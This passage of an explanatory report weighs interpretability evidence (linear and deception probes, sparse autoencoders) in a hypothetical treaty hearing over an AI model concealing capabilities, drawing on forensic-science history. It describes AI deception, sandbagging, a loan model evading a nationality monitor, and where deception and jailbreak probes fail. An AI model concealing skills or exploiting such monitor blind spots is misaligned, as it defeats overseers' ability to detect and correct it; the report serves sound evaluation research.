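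Those conclusions required a batch of lead to be uniform and unlike every other batch. The judges cited a 2002 study of a smelter's production records that contradicted both assumptions. The amount of tin could vary by 1,871% between the beginning and end of a single pour, and smelters had repeatedly shipped indistinguishable lead over many years. The judges also quoted a 1970 warning from the researchers who first developed the method. Those researchers could usually measure only three elements, and wrote that a match on all three did not show that two bullets came from the same lot.

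### Questions to put to a revision

Suppose the inspectors in the treaty dispute retrain their concealment probe before the hearing, and the accused state calls this an admission that the old one was no good. The tribunal could start by asking for the new probe's results on the same 10,000 transcripts. If the new probe flags 110 transcripts, including 100 of the 120 the old one flagged, the two versions largely agree. If only 10 of its 110 were among those 120, at least one version is mostly wrong.

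Retesting requires someone to keep the material. The 1992 committee wanted laboratories to preserve cells from its population samples so that scientists could check future techniques on them. The National Academies (1996), announcing the second report, called an independent retest an innocent suspect's best protection. For a model, the equivalent material is a copy of the exact version that the inspectors examined, along with the transcripts.

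But two versions of a method can agree without supporting the conclusion drawn from them. In 1988 the FBI began to replace its original method of measuring bullet lead, which used a nuclear reactor, with a different instrument. Peters testified that the two gave comparable results. They probably did, since both measured the lead correctly, but their agreement did not make the conclusion about its source any better founded. Similarly, two probes could agree on 100 transcripts because both react to open refusals.

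That suggests asking whether the fault lay in the measurement or in the inference from it. The answer doesn't separate the two histories neatly, because critics of DNA typing were also mainly attacking an inference. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fingering Statistics on OJ's DNA* (1994), the geneticist James Crow, who later chaired the second committee, calls the molecular biology "well laid" and describes the difficulties as matters of interpretation. Tobin could have described the chemical analysis of bullets in much the same way.

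DNA matching and bullet matching differed in how much they could still show after experts corrected the inference. Even under the 10% rule, which Lander had helped to write as a member of the first committee, a DNA match at four loci could give odds of millions to one. The most cautious statement about a bullet was that it might share a batch with anything from 12,000 to 35 million others. A tribunal can therefore ask the inspectors for a version of their claim weak enough for informed critics to accept, and check whether it still supports a breach finding. If the critics will agree only that the probe detects "something unusual", that probably isn't enough to support the finding.

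It also helps to know whether outside critics forced the change. Laboratories adopted short tandem repeats largely because typing them was faster and more precise, and most tools improve for reasons like these. The changes to DNA statistics and the end of bullet-lead analysis both followed outside criticism. Such criticism doesn't by itself discredit a method, since DNA typing survived it. A method tested only by its owners is in a weaker position, even if its history has been uneventful. The FBI used bullet-lead analysis for about four decades before an independent committee reviewed it.

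Finally, a tribunal can look at whether a method's critics and users came to agree. Lander and Budowle's joint article is strong evidence because the two had publicly taken opposing positions. But the FBI kept defending the foundation of bullet analysis, while Tobin thought the method had little or no value as evidence.

Experts can sound further apart than they are. In DNA trials, one expert might put the chance of a random match at one in many millions and another at one in a few thousand, and some judges concluded because of such differences that the science was unreliable. The 1996 committee thought that these experts differed mainly in how cautious they were. Their estimates need not conflict, just as someone who says that New York is more than 1,000 miles from Los Angeles doesn't contradict someone who says it is more than 2,000.

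### How far the comparison holds for AI

DNA typing had two advantages that interpretability may lack. Biologists already knew how people inherit DNA and why it differs between them. Scientists also had plenty of cases where they independently knew the right answer, so they could count errors. For example, a tester could take blood from two known people and check whether a laboratory told them apart. The FBI made 7.6 million pairwise comparisons of the profiles in its databank. No two profiles matched at all five loci, and the closest pair matched at three.

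Interpretability has no comparable theory. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't predict what concealment should look like inside a model or whether it looks the same in different models. Ground truth is also harder to get. Inspectors can train a model to hide a skill and check whether their probe detects it, but a model that learned to hide things on its own might do it differently.

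In one respect, the inspectors' probe is closer to bullet lead analysis than to DNA analysis. Software can record a model's activations almost perfectly, but the tribunal should give the inspectors hardly any credit for that precision, because nearly everything that could be wrong is in the step from the numbers to "concealment". Researchers took decades to look at the evidence about bullets in smelters' records, although it was available all along. Inspectors, however, can build and test their known cases before they accuse anyone.

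They might also reply that interpretability is healthier than bullet-lead analysis was, because its researchers publish their own failures. This is a good argument, but a limited one. Scientists argued about DNA typing in public, and Lander and Budowle counted more than 400 papers and 100 conferences by mid-1994. The FBI, by contrast, left part of its bullet-lead procedure unwritten. In a statement released by NACDL (2004), the association of American defence lawyers, Innocence Project co-director Barry Scheck said the report on bullet lead showed the value of "peer-reviewed, open science".

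Openness makes it more likely that someone will find an error, but it doesn't make a flawed method valid. The smelter study was open science too, and it helped end the use of bullet-lead evidence. Researchers deserve credit if they report that a probe can't distinguish concealment from an open refusal, but the inspectors still can't use the probe to prove concealment.

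## Judging linear probes

Linear probes have hardly changed in ten years, but researchers have become stricter about when to trust their results, usually because someone showed that a probe could score well for a bad reason.

### Building and testing a probe

To build a concealment probe, the inspectors need labelled examples, perhaps 1,000 transcripts in which the model conceals something and 1,000 in which it doesn't. They run the model on each one and record its activations at a single layer, often near the middle. Call this list of numbers h. The probe has one weight for each number in h, and the weights form a second list, w. It also has a constant, b. For each transcript it computes

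p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w·h is the same kind of weighted sum as the earlier concealment score. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1, which the inspectors can read as a probability of concealment. During training, a computer adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, until the concealing examples score close to 1 and the others close to 0.

The two-neuron model from earlier had weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If b is −4, the transcript with activations of 5 and 2.5 has a weighted sum of 5 and a score of 5 − 4 = 1, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.73. An honest transcript with activations of 1 and 1 scores 1.4 − 4 = −2.6, or a probability of 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 flags the same transcripts as the earlier pass mark of 4.

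The open refusal, with activations of 8 and 0, scores 0.69, so it gets a false flag. No threshold can separate it from a milder case of concealment, with activations of 4 and 3, that also scores 0.69. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove the false flag, but the inspectors would then miss the concealment.

The last step is to test the probe on held-out data, which are labelled transcripts that weren't used in training. A tribunal will want the detection rate, which is the share of concealing transcripts that the probe flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of honest transcripts that it flags. Many papers report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing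 probes, but a tribunal can learn little from it about how many innocent transcripts a probe will flag.

### Probes that memorise

Early probing papers were mostly about grammar. Researchers trained a probe to predict, say, each word's part of speech from a model's activations, and took high accuracy as a sign that the model had learned grammar. But the probe might have learned the grammar during its own training.

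In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well a probe can do by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. A language model can't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as the first probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones.

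On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, though the two probes' accuracy on the real labels was nearly the same. The comparison with random labels also changed a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly more selective on the second.

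Other researchers agreed that probes need a control but disputed the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that selectivity ranked its own kind of probe last, although its other tests had favored that probe. Researchers continued to use control tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). A tribunal could fairly say that specialists expect a control, but it couldn't name a design they all endorse.

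### Information that the model doesn't use

A model can hold information that has no effect on its output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by deleting the information. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on the activations of BERT, another early language model, and removed the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words.

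A probe of BERT could identify where phrases began with 85% accuracy. Yet deleting that information changed BERT's word prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%, so word prediction did not seem to depend on it at that point in the model. Deleting detailed parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop came from the amount deleted, since deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5%. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much word prediction depended on the information.

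A finding that a model doesn't use some information applies only to the layer and task tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, deleting information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.25 for deleting random directions.

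### The truth probe that found Alice's opinion

Someone has to label the training examples, which is a problem if nobody knows what the model believes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. They answered questions such as "Are cats mammals?" with both "Yes" and "No" and recorded the model's activations for each version. They trained the probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't both near 0.5.

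Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The first penalty is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01, because the two numbers add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The second is the square of the smaller number, 0.2² = 0.04. Training reduces the total of these penalties over all the questions. The hope was that few things inside a model besides truth would behave so consistently.

The probes were right on 71.2% of questions on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. When the prompt was made misleading by starting it with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. Probes therefore seemed able to find accurate information inside a model even when its answers were false, which is very close to what a treaty inspector wants.

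A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency test does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter k, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with the property, and the reverse for the others. The two numbers for each question then add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the penalty is zero.

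The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to see whether training produces them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In another experiment, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

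### Deception probes on new lies and new models

Recent work has mostly gone back to using labels. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how it is trained in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researcher gives the model a simple statement of fact twice, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Since the statement is the same both times, the probe can't rely on its wording.

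Goldowsky-Dill's probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, but it sometimes flagged completely honest answers. Another team later reproduced the probe on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, for *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026).

Natarajan and colleagues then tried the recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.984, when the model was told to lie about itself, down to 0.374, when it was pressured to contradict facts it knew. On deliberate underperformance it was 0.518, about chance. The probe also flagged a good deal of harmless fiction. In one case, it flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts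 when a model departs from its assigned role.

They also trained 2,000 probes to find out what makes one better than another. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance, far more than the layer or the training facts. They got almost the same figure on Llama 3.3 70B. With the best wording for each of the ten sets, the average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797. However, they chose those wordings after seeing the results, and an inspector would have to choose beforehand.

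The inspectors in the treaty dispute would probably find Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, more worrying. Their logistic probe, the kind in the formula above, learned from ordinary lies told by a chatbot. They then tested it on four other kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1 24B:

| Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity or trait, on instruction | 0.84 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, which the model has orders to keep secret | 0.56 |
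| Choosing a wrong answer to a question with a harmful purpose | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 |

The last kind of lie is the closest to concealing a capability. A score of 0.13 means that the probe scored an honest answer higher than a lie 87% of the time, and at the usual threshold of 0.5 it caught practically none of the lies. Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer". The inspectors could reverse the probe's answers, but only if they already knew which kind of lie it was. Using a shallower layer raised the third score from 0.31 to 0.64 and left the fourth almost unchanged.

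But the information was in the model. A new probe trained on half of the examples of hazardous knowledge, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about deception, scored 0.95 on the other half. Natarajan and colleagues got at least 0.993 on nine of their ten sets when they trained and tested on the same set. Probes do well on the kind of lie they were trained on but may fail completely on another, and inspectors can't be sure which kind an accused state's model would produce.

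Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the newest rates at a fixed threshold in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, put them under pressure, and compared what the agents reported with what they had done. A probe for outright false reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the false reports when the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate. It caught 56.8% at a 2% false positive rate and all of them at 5%.

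That test had only 37 false reports, so each one changes the detection rate by almost three percentage points. The false positive rates are also for single turns of a conversation, but one flagged turn flags the whole transcript. Jobs took 16 turns on average, so the rate for innocent transcripts could well be higher.

A probe fits only one model, so researchers train a new one for each model and compare the scores. This comparison can mislead because the scores can depend on the prompts used to train the probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes it is being tested. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher. Noël wrote 36 pairs of training prompts and varied only which pair was used. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94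 with one pair and −0.82 with another.

Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores. When Noël also varied details that published descriptions omit, such as which layers to include and how to treat blank spaces, those details explained 27.5%. Noël's study has a single author and doesn't concern deception, but its results agree with what Natarajan and colleagues found about wording. A treaty that names "a linear probe for deception" without specifying the training prompts leaves out most of what determines the result.

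### Examples that nobody can label with confidence

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), argues that researchers mostly lack the ground truth needed to test a deception probe. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. In one case, a model was trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. The model may have planned this, or training may have instilled a habit of harsher wording. The researchers who discuss this case think habit is more likely. Under a treaty that forbids *deliberate*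 concealment, this distinction would decide whether there was a violation.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one widely used honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a possible break-in from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a thriller, describing its own rigid posture before assuring the President that all was well. The test would count this as dishonest, but the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

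A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it stuck to this so firmly that they doubt it was lying. They add that a test may suit one model but not another. For example, when asked a question whose answer would supposedly help someone build a bioweapon, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose.

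Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this by counting a report as deceptive if it misleads the user about something in the record, whatever the model intended. This makes their labels easier to defend, but a probe trained on them can't show that a model deceived anyone deliberately.

### Probes at work in Gemini

Google already uses probes in Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. The labels for this task are much clearer, because security experts can read a request and say whether it is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings shaped Google's deployed probes. The table gives error rates for a plain linear probe and for the design the researchers selected for further work.

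| Kind of text | Plain linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Attacks using known tricks to get round safeguards missed | 70.48% | 2.41% |
| Ordinary short coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short questions about security flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% |

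The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores over the whole text. These prompts could run to about a million tokens (words or parts of words), so a short harmful request barely changed the average. Giving more weight to the highest-scoring passage cut the share of long attacks it missed to 1.73%, but the probe then flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network and then finds the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, so it is no longer linear. It still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

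Google can tolerate such errors because a single flag has small consequences. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same check, so it can screen everything and pass doubtful cases to the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. They also counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing a threshold.

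Google's use of probes is decent evidence that they are useful for screening, and an inspector may cite it to the tribunal. But those probes detect what users are asking for, so Google can check a flag by reading the request. There is no equally simple way to check a flag for deliberate concealment.

### What a flag supports

If a probe has passed its controls, its output supports the claim that some information is present in the model's activations and that a simple formula can read it. The inspectors still have to show that they have named the information correctly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. If a neuron is active for every one of them, that data can't show whether it responds to doctors or to men. A researcher needs examples of female doctors,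 or of men in other jobs, to find out. The inspectors' controls separate possible explanations in the same way, and should include honest role-play as well as open refusals.

Both the model that writes a lie and a model that only reads it may represent the fact that it is a lie. Zhang and colleagues couldn't access the activations of the Gemini models that wrote their test transcripts, so they fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe picked out false reports quite well, although GLM-4.7-Flash had only read them.

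The inspectors would need a causal intervention, with a random removal as a comparison, to claim that the model acted on the information. They would need experiments like those Smith and colleagues recommend to claim intent. These change what the model believes and test whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model that hides a skill only while it thinks the inspectors don't know about it looks more deliberate than one that denies the skill whatever it has been told.

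### Improvement or repudiation?

The first decade of probing looks more like DNA typing than like bullet-lead analysis. Critics showed that a probe's accuracy could come from memorising and that models may not use the information a probe finds. Researchers responded with control tasks and removal tests. They gave up some of their larger claims, but the narrower claim that probes can find information in activations held up.

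The label-free truth probe fared worse. As with bullet analysis, the measurements were sound but didn't support the conclusion drawn from them. This failure discredits only one way of training a probe. In the same experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used an ordinary probe trained with labels as the standard of good performance.

Old and new versions of a deception probe agree poorly. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and found that their scores fell into four groups. So if the inspectors retrained their probe with a differently worded prompt, it might flag largely different transcripts, and the tribunal would have no obvious reason to prefer either set.

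The critics and users of probes overlap. Bilal Chughtai helped to build the 2025 deception probe, then co-wrote the paper on why such detectors are hard to evaluate, and also worked on the Gemini probes. This is a little like Lander and Budowle writing together, but they announced that their dispute was over, while Chughtai and his co-authors say the examples needed to settle this one don't yet exist. As a next step, Natarajan and colleagues want a separate probe for each kind of deception an organisation fears, while Moustafa and colleagues suggest a set of specialised probes with a mechanism to choose between them. Under either proposal, inspectors would still have to guess how the model might lie.

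## Judging sparse autoencoders and the reading of single neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to free inspectors from guessing how a model might lie. Training one requires no labelled examples and produces a dictionary with thousands of entries, any of which might represent concealment. In mid-2024 many interpretability researchers were putting much of their effort into SAEs. By March 2025 one of the leading teams had published tests in which SAEs performed worse than the plain linear probe, and in October 2026 a well-known researcher disputed the theory that had made SAEs seem necessary.

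### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the model's activations, h, into a longer list, f, with one number for each dictionary entry:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁).

W₁ is a table of weights and b₁ is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry is either inactive or has a positive strength. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

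ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

The columns of W₂ are those directions. During training, a computer adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer designs penalise the number of active entries instead.

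To see what the penalty does in the two-neuron model, suppose the dictionary has three entries: "concealment", which is 0.6 of the first neuron and 0.8 of the second; "open refusal", which is the first neuron alone; and "role-play", which is the second neuron alone. If a transcript gives the activations 3 and 4, the SAE could reconstruct them with zero error from either 5 units of concealment or 3 units of open refusal and 4 of role-play. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first explanation and 0.7 for the second, so training favours the one with a single entry.

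A good dictionary could also fix the probe's false positive. The linear probe gave the same score to a transcript of open refusal, with activations of 8 and 0, and to one of mild concealment, with activations of 4 and 3. An SAE could rebuild the first from 8 units of "open refusal" and none of "concealment", and the second from 1.75 units of "open refusal" and 3.75 of "concealment", so an inspector could tell them apart.

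The example assumes that the SAE has already learned the right three entries. The loss has no term for concealment, so training finds whatever directions let the SAE rebuild the activations accurately from few entries. A person or another AI model labels the entries afterwards. Real dictionaries are far too big to check by hand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published the tests of March 2025, trained some SAEs with about 131,000 entries for a single layer of a medium-sized model, Gemma 2 9B.

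### Why researchers thought they needed one

Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI described a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about its cause. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis in detail.

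If superposition is right, the concepts that share a neuron may be unrelated, sharing it only because they rarely interfere with each other. Studying neurons one at a time would then be largely a waste of effort, and researchers would first have to separate the concepts mixed together in the activations. An SAE has more entries than there are neurons, so it could in principle give each concept its own entry.

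Leading AI companies adopted SAEs quickly. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers trained them on a small one-layer model, and in 2024 they applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. That same year OpenAI applied SAEs to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. An inspector giving evidence in the summer of 2024 could truthfully have told a tribunal that three of the leading AI companies used the method.

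The tribunal could not have learned how often any of these methods was wrong. As Smith and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of a language model's "true" features to compare with an SAE's entries. Researchers relied on substitutes, such as the reconstruction error and the average quality of the labels. Average label quality can mislead badly. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most entries each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable entries account for nearly all of the reconstruction. Its average label quality would still be excellent. They recommend giving more weight to entries that are active more often.

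### DeepMind's test on unfamiliar jailbreaks

The DeepMind team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful. It chose the task of detecting users' harmful intentions, which someone might want done whether or not they cared about interpretability. It compared probes built from SAE entries with an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations.

Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training, such as telling it to play an amoral character. The team also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The training set had 4,046 examples. The most important test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

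Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on this unfamiliar material. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may fit accidental patterns in its training examples. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful entries would be less likely to do so.

The linear probe instead did better than the SAE probes, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar material and 0.999 on unfamiliar material. A probe using the single best SAE entry could not fit its training examples. One using about 20 entries was nearly perfect on familiar material but distinctly worse on unfamiliar material. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

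Another experiment suggests part of the reason. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. This lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test material and by 0.048 on unfamiliar material. The SAE had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, and the loss showed mainly in the unfamiliar cases, which are almost by definition the ones inspectors would be working on.

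The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the test data. In an early version of the test, one of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless set contained questions. It removed this and similar clues before running the comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the final scores probably understate what the SAEs contributed.

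Smith and colleagues considered several possible explanations for the SAEs' poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail. If it is, the SAEs may have learned those concepts poorly or missed some of them. The SAEs may also have had entries for accidental patterns that were just as good as their entries for the real ones. The team became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar material.

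A tribunal should be equally careful not to dismiss SAE evidence as meaningless, because the test shows only that an SAE did worse than a probe at one particular job. But an inspector who brings SAE evidence to a hearing now has to explain why they didn't use a probe, which takes less compute and appears to be more accurate.

### Other comparisons, and dictionaries that disagree

One failure might have been bad luck, and Smith and colleagues wrote that they would not have changed direction because of it alone. Several other results came out at about the same time. In a study presented at the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with other probes on a wide variety of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes performed better only rarely, when many of the training labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. Apollo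 Research found that linear probes were also better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is the closest of these tests to what a treaty inspector would do.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a method can detect a concept and whether it can steer a model towards it. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a rap verse mocking SAEs, mentions that SAEs did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench. The notes also describe training an SAE as "more art than science".

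Researchers at Anthropic found some evidence in favor of SAEs, which had a slight advantage in detecting requests to misuse biology. They recorded each SAE feature's highest value across the prompt, which helps when the telling words are scattered. Kantamneni and colleagues thought that other kinds of probe could also draw on words from across the prompt.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent and should count as less than two separate findings. But DeepMind's researchers had good reason to want SAEs to succeed, and a negative result from people who have invested years in a method deserves more trust than their praise would. The California court was troubled by Lieutenant Nash's evidence on voiceprints because he had a similar stake in that method.

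For a tribunal, the most awkward finding may be that retraining an SAE from different random starting numbers, or a different "seed", gives a different SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. About 30% of the entries had a counterpart in the other SAE.

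Two dictionaries can both be useful even if they divide the same model into different features. This becomes a problem when an inspector says that entry 48,210 is the model's concealment feature. The accused state could train its own SAE on the same model and data, with another seed, and truthfully report that this SAE has no such entry. A tribunal could ask the inspectors to train several SAEs and rely only on entries that consistently reappear, but even those entries might have the wrong labels.

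A general entry can also stay inactive on some of its examples because a narrower entry activates instead, which researchers call "feature absorption". An entry for lying might be inactive on lies about hazardous knowledge, and an inspector who looked only at that entry would miss them.

Finally, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got apparent signs of brain activity from the standard analysis. An inspector could check for this problem by running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If a "concealment" entry turns up there too, the label is not evidence that the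 trained model conceals anything.

### Which laboratories cut back

Smith and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced that the team would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority in favor of work that included comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive. They thought the field had probably put too much effort into SAEs. They also wrote that they were not giving up on SAEs, that SAEs were still good for exploring mysterious failures, and that it was extremely hard to tell which of their faults were fixable. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. A state would therefore be exaggerating if it told a tribunal that Google had abandoned SAEs.

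Anthropic kept using SAEs. In March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's announcement, it described an exercise in which researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools they used. Anthropic also used SAE features in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, to study how the model reacted to signs that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June call SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduce a new variety that averages over a turn of conversation. The company asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so they are better evidence of what its researchers work on than of how well the tools perform.

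The two companies disagree less than their decisions suggest. Both use SAEs to get ideas about what is happening inside a model, and those ideas still have to be checked by other means. In the hidden-objective audit, for example, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the objective themselves.

### The case that neurons were readable all along

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, argues that the field should never have needed sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability start-up that is to place researchers at OpenAI. The essay disputes evidence he helped produce, since he and Chris Olah found the example in 2019 that researchers first used to introduce superposition. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

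That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In the 2019 example, the model seemed to store its car feature across some unrelated dog neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

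Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, rather than more unrelated concepts as superposition would lead one to expect. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

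The claim about language models matters more for a treaty. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He and his colleagues later did preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a recent Chinese model, counting each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "neuron poles". They estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

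The models, the tools and the criteria all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the two don't measure the same thing. The criteria are also flexible, as Cammarata admits. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He describes this as growth into neighbouring territory and theorizes that most apparent polysemanticity arises this way. Someone else might count the same neuron as having two meanings. He also notes that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

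This flexibility does little harm in research, but it could do a lot at a hearing, where the question might be whether a neuron that responds to "hiding something" also responds to keeping a user's password private.

### The experiments of November 2026

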